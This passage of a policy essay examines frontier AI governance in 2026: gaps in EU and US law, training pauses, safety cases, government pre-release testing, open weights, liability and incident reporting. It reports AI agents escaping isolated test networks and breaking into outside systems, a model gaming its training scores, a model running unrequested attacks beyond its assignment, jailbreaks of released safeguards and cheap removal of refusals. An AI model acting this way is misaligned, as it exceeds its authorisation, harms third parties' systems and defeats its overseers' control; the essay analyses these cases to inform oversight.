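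The EU's exclusion of research models probably exempts the model that led the attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar limit: it covers released models, but internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, is easier to bring under the Act. But the Commission couldn't impose fines until August, and neither law clearly required OpenAI to stop the test when the alarm went off in June.

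Ordinary laws against breaking into computers also apply, but a prosecutor usually has to prove that a person meant to do it. Legislators could close most of these gaps by making unauthorised access to outside systems reportable, even if the model is not for sale and no one is hurt.

### Pauses, and a withdrawn promise to pause

Both companies stopped some of their training without a legal order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the halt on 18 August. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

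Anthropic had intervened in its own training before the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February it discarded three days of training on one model that had begun to game its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model practises, for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of these environments. After the July disclosures it paused higher-risk training and external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. The public learned of all this on 31 August, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

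To test how much faulty environments matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other companies' computers. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic ran the simulations itself and deliberately gave the model heavy exposure to these environments, so the results don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. They still give good reason to require developers to check environments before a run starts, which costs less than discarding the run afterwards.

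These pauses were real, and OpenAI says its own caused great cost and delay, but most of them followed an embarrassment. Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of whether a company will keep its promise when a competitor is close behind. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

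The change can reasonably be defended, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The same risk is a reason for a rule that binds all the leading developers at once, and both companies have since moved towards supporting one. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the industry's pace. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

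When a large developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 mainly requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule may cover only the legally required framework if a company keeps a separate voluntary policy, as OpenAI does. Legislators could require each company to keep a single framework and to wait 90 days before weakening it, so that regulators and staff could object first.

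### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that companies and governments borrow the method from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

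Suppose a team argues in such a document that its isolated test network lets an agent escape in one run out of 1,000, and that its monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one run in 10,000 ends in an unnoticed escape, or three in 30,000 runs. Without monitors, as in the July tests, all 30 escapes would go unnoticed. Because the team has to write down that its monitors are running, a colleague can check whether they are.

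Under OpenAI's proposal, a team member does that checking by looking for holes in the argument and writing a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

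This arrangement is weak because everyone with a veto works for the company, and because their decision rests on an argument that nobody yet knows how to make rigorous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This argument is harder to make for a model in training, because its abilities change during the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may not reach the standard of those used in nuclear power. A government could still require safety cases and give a licensed verifier the full text, provided nobody treated them as proof of safety.

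Some of the underlying practices are easier to turn into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. An inspector can check for a network connection much more easily than they can evaluate an argument.

OpenAI also appears to want industry-wide limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, describes a plan under which developers would have to show that safeguards work before passing agreed levels of ability. The plan reportedly leaves undecided both the first level and how developers would pass it.

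### When AI does the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But people had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

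Automated research may shorten the time between a warning and the next, more capable model. It can also put AI in charge of checking AI. OpenAI expects its models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A regulator that knew only a company's total research output would not know whether people or AI were doing the safety checks.

According to Lau and colleagues, the disclosure and audit duties in Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would apply when AI helps build new models with little human involvement. The bill will need a common measure of that involvement. Suppose an AI leads 60 research tasks of one hour each, while people lead 40 tasks of ten hours each. The AI leads 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the hours, so two companies with the same laboratory could honestly report very different numbers. It would be more useful to ask which safety jobs AI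 does, which decisions still need a person's approval, and how often people overrule the AI.

### Trade secrets, false alarms and regulators' skill

Developers have good reason to protect their training methods from competitors and foreign governments. METR's inquiry at OpenAI suggests that outside scrutiny is possible while protecting them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR still concluded that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to its findings. A law could similarly limit what a regulator publishes without limiting what it sees.

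OpenAI's control over the scope of the inquiry is harder to defend. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warnings. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's response and planned fixes, though a regulator would want to examine both. METR stands by its conclusions but admits it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. A compulsory inquiry, with terms set by the regulator, would reduce that pressure.

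False alarms are a practical problem because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a month, ten of which contain a dangerous action. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them real. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 500 hours a month, the work of roughly three full-time staff. A large developer can afford that, but a government office that received every alert could easily overlook the nine real ones. Companies should therefore do the first check and report what they confirm. Their dismissals should be open to outside review, because Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed faulty training environments as false alarms. A law could make companies keep a record of dismissed alerts and let an auditor recheck a random sample.

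Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, although this varies a great deal. That would be a heavy burden for a small laboratory, which is another reason to limit the requirement to the largest developers and the most capable models.

Doubts about regulators' skill are well founded. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In California, incident reports go to an emergency services office. Public testers also need the same containment rules as companies, because even specialists can have accidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

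But a regulator doesn't have to do everything itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside researchers to establish what a model did, whether particular training runs caused it, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner. An agency with a small staff could order the narrow investigation within days, commission the full one, and decide whether the tests may resume while it waits for the full findings.

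## Who decides on release, and how open it may be

In most countries, a developer's managers decide whether people outside the company may use a newly trained model, which people may use it, and in what form. Governments became much more involved in 2026, mostly because models had become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

### From a finished model to a launch

Release decisions usually rest on two sets of tests. The developer's staff measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, then try to get round the safeguards. Outsiders often repeat some of these tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found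 a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

The developer also decides who gets access. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model that day. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

| | Developer decides alone | Government tests, developer decides | Authority can refuse |
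|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Executive Order 14409; UK AI Security Institute | American AI Security Act, a House bill |
| Who tests | The developer and testers it chooses | The same people, plus government specialists if the developer agrees | The same people, plus the National Security Agency (NSA) by right |
| How long | As long as the developer likes | Under the US order, up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
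| Who can say no | The developer | The developer | The NSA, in most cases |
| Main weakness | The company earns money by saying yes | Testing depends on goodwill | Approval may rest on a test that missed something |

### When the developer decides alone

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. People who trust developers to decide on release hope they will act on their own test results in this way.

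But the public learned of the decision from the press, and outsiders can't tell how bad the results were or how close the company came to going ahead. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in at Hugging Face. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do without such scrutiny.

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves release decisions with the companies but adds oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document committing the six signatories to safety policies, risk reviews and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The committee might stop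 a release, since directors can overrule managers, but the auditor can only report.

### Thirty days of government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

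Under the order's text, the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model. Some press accounts, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), instead describe them as a period before public release. Under the text, a developer that gives partners the model a month before the public could give officials up to two months before the public launch.

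An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it because he feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests on a finished model, but not an eight-week trial like the one with biology novices. The order's test also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help make a biological weapon.

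The agencies met their 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since published questions end up in training data, but that doesn't justify withholding the procedure, such as who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence over trust in institutions.

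Voluntary testing began before the order. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US testing centre, which by this summer was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers to give it access and can't block a release.

### What government tests have changed

Three cases from 2026 show what governments can achieve without a formal power to refuse.

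On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI started a limited preview the next day and told customers the government had asked for it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

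CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then lifted the limits, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the launch date as 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government clearly changed the launch date, but it is much less clear that its tests changed the model.

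The government went further with Anthropic. Three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the ban the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

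The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. This is a company's account of its own product, but the order gave Anthropic no specific reasons that an outsider could weigh against that account.

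Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Government pressure did change a released product here, but the finding came from another company's researchers after launch. The government's own testers had attacked the safeguards before the release went ahead.

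Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In simulations, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. OpenAI had already restricted Astra's cyber functions because of its own "critical" rating, so the British result probably supported that restriction more than it caused it.

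An older case shows more directly that a government test can improve a product. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works well for flaws like these, which the developer also wants to fix and can fix cheaply. It gives much less protection when acting on the result would mean giving up a launch.

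### An authority that can refuse

The export-control order showed that the US government can already stop a model, but only abruptly. Several members of Congress want a regular review that starts before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. Before first releasing a covered model, or after substantially changing it, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would cover abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

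The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which makes the bill very close to licensing. However, the developer could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but it also lets models through without a full review when the agency is overworked. If the NSA could handle two reviews at a time and each took the full 60 days, it would finish about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 new or substantially changed models in a year, about eight would be released without a completed review.

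Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can't replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He is probably right about the clearances. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own use for a model that can do the same. A civilian testing centre could run the review with help from NSA specialists, which would keep the agency's interest in the model out of the final decision.

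In September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, but that bill would apply only after an incident.

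After the June episode, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. It had lost access to its own product overnight, so it has an obvious interest in fixed rules, as do its customers.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, widening access step by step and watching for trouble in between. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) that developers of frontier models begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, and consider publishing the weights only when they are confident in how they manage the risks.

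Restrictions can also apply to particular abilities. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

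Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows why defenders might get such functions first. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Between April and June, Anthropic expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200. The United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals, so most of them can't be among the 200. But if the companies that write the hospitals' software are included, one repair can reach thousands of hospitals, provided they install it.

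Whoever chooses the trusted partners has considerable power. Mondaq notes that the executive order contains no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware says this worry is not hypothetical, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued. Published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected applicants would reduce the danger with few drawbacks.

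Small early stages also miss rare problems. Suppose one user in 10,000 would trigger a serious failure. A preview with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a launch to 100,000 users would almost certainly do so. A preview can catch common faults and give defenders time, but the developer still needs to monitor the model after the public launch and be able to withdraw it.

### What changes when the weights are public

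Publishing a model's weights makes its release irreversible. The June order worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every copy. An order against an open-weight model would not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with further training that cost under $200. The UK institute's test of Astra with its classifiers off therefore gives a rough idea of what anyone could do with such a model if its developer published the weights. Developers can make removal harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the data made small models resist a good deal of later training on biological threats.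 But the method suits specialised knowledge better than hacking, which draws on the ordinary programming skill that customers want.

Openness has substantial benefits. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and small companies can adapt it without paying its developer for every request. A hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. When the June order took Fable 5 offline, customers around the world lost access for almost three weeks because of a dispute between one company and one government. A hospital running its own open-weight model would have been unaffected. This is a strong reason for a country without a leading developer to want good open models, whatever it decides about the most dangerous ones.

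### How long the gap lasts

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are now a year old. On the more recent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in late September 2026, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Index points don't convert directly into months, but the gap has not closed.

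An average can also hide capabilities that matter to a regulator. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the particular flaws Amazon reported, although Fable 5 was the stronger model overall. A lag counted from public release also shrinks whenever a closed developer holds a model back, even if open developers are working no faster.

A lag of three to eight months gives a government time for some kinds of work:

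| Task | Time needed | Fits into 3 months? | Fits into 8 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-5.6 during its limited preview | 13 days | Yes | Yes |
| Setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, as the executive order requires | 30 days, by the order's deadline | Yes | Yes |
| The NSA review in the American AI Security Act | Up to 60 days | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory trial like the one with biology novices | About 8 months, including publication | No | Barely |
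| Hiring the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, counted from enactment | Up to 18 months | No | No |

Governments can use the gap to test a closed model and warn the people who maintain vulnerable software. The gap is too short to write a new law after the warning arrives, so any power to act has to exist beforehand. The executive order's clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, is a sensible use of the time. It would help even if the next dangerous model came from a developer not subject to American law.

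### Rules for open models in Europe and the United States

The EU's exemption for open models doesn't cover every model with public weights. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer also can't charge for the model, forbid commercial use, or require special permission above a certain number of users.

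The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer may still publish such a model's weights, but it must assess and reduce risks from copies it can't see or change. It would have to do nearly all of that work before publication, so the EU's rules are considerably stricter for open models than the exemption implies.

American policy favours openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, and the executive order explicitly declines to authorise permits for activities including "publication". The main exception concerns China. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices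 and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill would protect government systems from hidden flaws in these models, but it would not stop criminals from downloading them.

### What evidence would justify a limit

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model, and officials think there is a 2% chance that criminals could use it to cause an extra $100 million of damage a month. If the developer hosted the model, it could fix or withdraw the model after a month, so the expected damage would be $2 million. If it published the weights and the danger lasted two years, the expected damage would be $48 million. But if someone else would publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, this release would add only six months of danger, and the expected damage would be $12 million, which the benefits of openness might well exceed.

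Limits on release therefore need evidence about the alternatives as well as the model. Testers should first remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and then run the new model and the best downloadable one on the same tasks. If the downloadable model completes 10 of 100 simulated attacks and the new one completes 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if the new one completes 45, chance is very unlikely to explain it.

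Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easy it is to obtain. The same criteria would work for open weights. Published weights are always easy to obtain, so the decision to release them depends on the first three criteria. Officials would also need some evidence that success in a simulation carries over to real targets, because tests can overstate or understate the danger.

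A large, repeatable advantage in a task that could cause severe harm would justify delaying a model's release for download and offering only hosted access in the meantime. The delay should end on a fixed date unless officials publish new findings, or sooner if an equally capable model becomes available for download. General suspicion of open models would not justify a delay, and neither, on Anthropic's evidence, would the bypass that took Fable 5 offline.

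## Who is responsible for harm after release

Limits on release lower the risk from a model but don't remove it, so a national strategy also has to settle who must prevent, report and pay for harm that occurs after release. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples has an assistant that answers patients' questions after they go home. A small firm made it by training a foundation model further on clinical letters. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the assistant tells her she can. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and three days later she is back in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

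### Who could have stopped it

| | What it knew | What it didn't know | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model sometimes gets drug combinations wrong | That patients were relying on the model | Warn the firms that build on the model |
| Modifier (the firm) | The clinical letters rarely mentioned painkillers sold without a prescription | How well the developer had tested the model on medicines | Check answers against a drug database |
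| Deployer (the hospital) | The patient takes warfarin | How either company had tested its product | Send questions about medicines to a pharmacist |

The hospital, the developer and the firm could each have prevented the injury, but some more easily than others. The hospital could have had a pharmacist answer every question about medicines, but it would then have lost much of its reason for buying the assistant. The developer could correct this error, but it can't anticipate every question in every industry that uses its model. The firm could have compared each answer with a standard list of dangerous drug combinations, which would have protected patients at all its hospitals.

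The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. In this case, that is probably the firm. The answer would change if the developer had known about the error and not disclosed it, or if the hospital had ignored earlier complaints, so the rules must also require both to share what they know.

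### What the developer owes the firm

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give downstream firms enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence and input types, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include test results, which the developer keeps for the authorities. A developer could therefore complete the list without mentioning drug combinations, though it would then have trouble claiming that the firm understood the model's limits. Under the Act's open-source exemption, the firm might have received no documentation.

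Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm would take on a developer's duties if its further training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴. Suppose the firm trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 million letters of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and goes through them three times. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the limit. If the firm can't find out how much computation the developer used, the limit falls to one third of 10²³, still far more than the firm's training takes.

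A modifier that does cross the limit has to document only its own changes. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety, as the cheap removal of Llama 2's refusals showed. A better test would also consider the modification's effect, such as whether it weakened a safeguard the developer had described. Bommasani and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote, suggesting that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and for a company that modifies its model.

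### The hospital and its regulators

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the firm and the hospital if the assistant's purpose is "high-risk". The firm must then test the assistant's accuracy, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must appoint competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the firm about serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Rules for listed sensitive uses, such as emergency triage, hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The assistant probably falls under the later date, because EU law normally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device.

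Patients have some protection in the meantime. Medical device law requires most such software to pass an outside assessment before sale, and its maker must report serious incidents within 15 days. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but a 2016 law exempts some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can check the basis of the advice. The exemption does not cover tools that advise patients directly.

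Sector regulators like these know which drug combinations are dangerous, which an AI office might not, but they have little authority over the model's developer. The FDA could make the firm repair its assistant while the same error remained in the model and appeared in a pharmacy's chatbot or a fitness app. The developer and the other firms need to learn of the error, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing incident reports with the agencies that have expertise in each field, and giving those agencies power to pass anonymised findings to industry.

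### Suing for the injury

In the EU, the patient could bring a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, if the assistant went on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product whether the hospital installs it or uses it online. She would have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless.

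An injured patient could sue the firm as the assistant's manufacturer and the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can collect full compensation from either. She can't inspect the model, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if they refuse. It can also presume the defect or its link to the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her account is likely.

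Her case still has gaps. A developer that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, so she could sue only the firm under the directive. The directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, so the firm might argue that bad advice is like an error in a medical textbook. Treating the assistant as software that malfunctioned seems more natural, but courts haven't yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules. If the hospital was careless, she would have to rely on her own country's negligence law. The Commission proposed a directive to help people prove fault in AI cases but dropped it in 2025.

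The United States has no comparable federal statute, and courts there apply mostly state law to chatbots.

| Case | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Parents sued in August 2025; OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 |
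| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 |

The judge in *Garcia* allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That would help the patient, because a missing drug check is a design choice. But the case settled before a jury or appeals court tested the ruling.

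*Walters* is more useful to the firm. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and because the one person who read the false claim didn't believe it. The patient did believe the assistant and acted on its advice, so a warning in small print should count for less. She would also have a good claim against the hospital if courts followed the Canadian tribunal that in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

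### Harm that lawsuits miss

A transcript would prove what the assistant told this patient, but other injuries leave no such record. Suppose the hospital's doctors get used to good drafts and check them less carefully, and serious bleeding among discharged patients rises from 20 to 22 cases per 10,000. Among 500,000 patients, the software has caused 100 extra cases, but each patient with a bleed has only a 9% chance (2 in 22) of being one of them. All of these patients would lose in court if each had to prove that the software more likely than not caused her injury.

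People are also unlikely to sue over small losses, such as an hour wasted on a false alarm, even if half a million people each lose an hour. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used only for work. Claims for discrimination or purely financial loss have to be brought under other laws.

Patients who win in court may still not be paid in full. If 40 patients win €250,000 each from a firm with €2 million in assets and insurance, they each get €50,000, a fifth of what they are owed. The developer's shared liability would help, and the directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms. Compulsory insurance would also help, and would give insurers a reason to ask whether the firm checks its answers against a drug database.

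### When a company has to report

A lawsuit over one patient's bleeding might take years, but the hospital's other patients need the error fixed this week. Incident reports are supposed to be faster. The two main regimes for developers of the most advanced models differ considerably.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
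| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

SB 53 wouldn't require a report of the patient's bleeding, since nobody stole the model or lost control of it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California set a much higher bar than in earlier drafts, which reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments less able to deal with future harms. The EU code covers serious harm to health, but it applies only to signatories whose models are in the top category. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations normally isn't. Only the older duty on makers of medical devices would lead to a report.

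The EU code also requires developers to look for incidents in sources such as news stories, police reports and research papers, and to make it easy for downstream firms and users to report problems. This partly solves the hospital's problem of whom to call. Britain has no equivalent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress, among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

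### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website shows where delays arise when nobody has a duty to report. The model was internal, so the accident happened before release, but a regulator would face the same delays with a product on sale.

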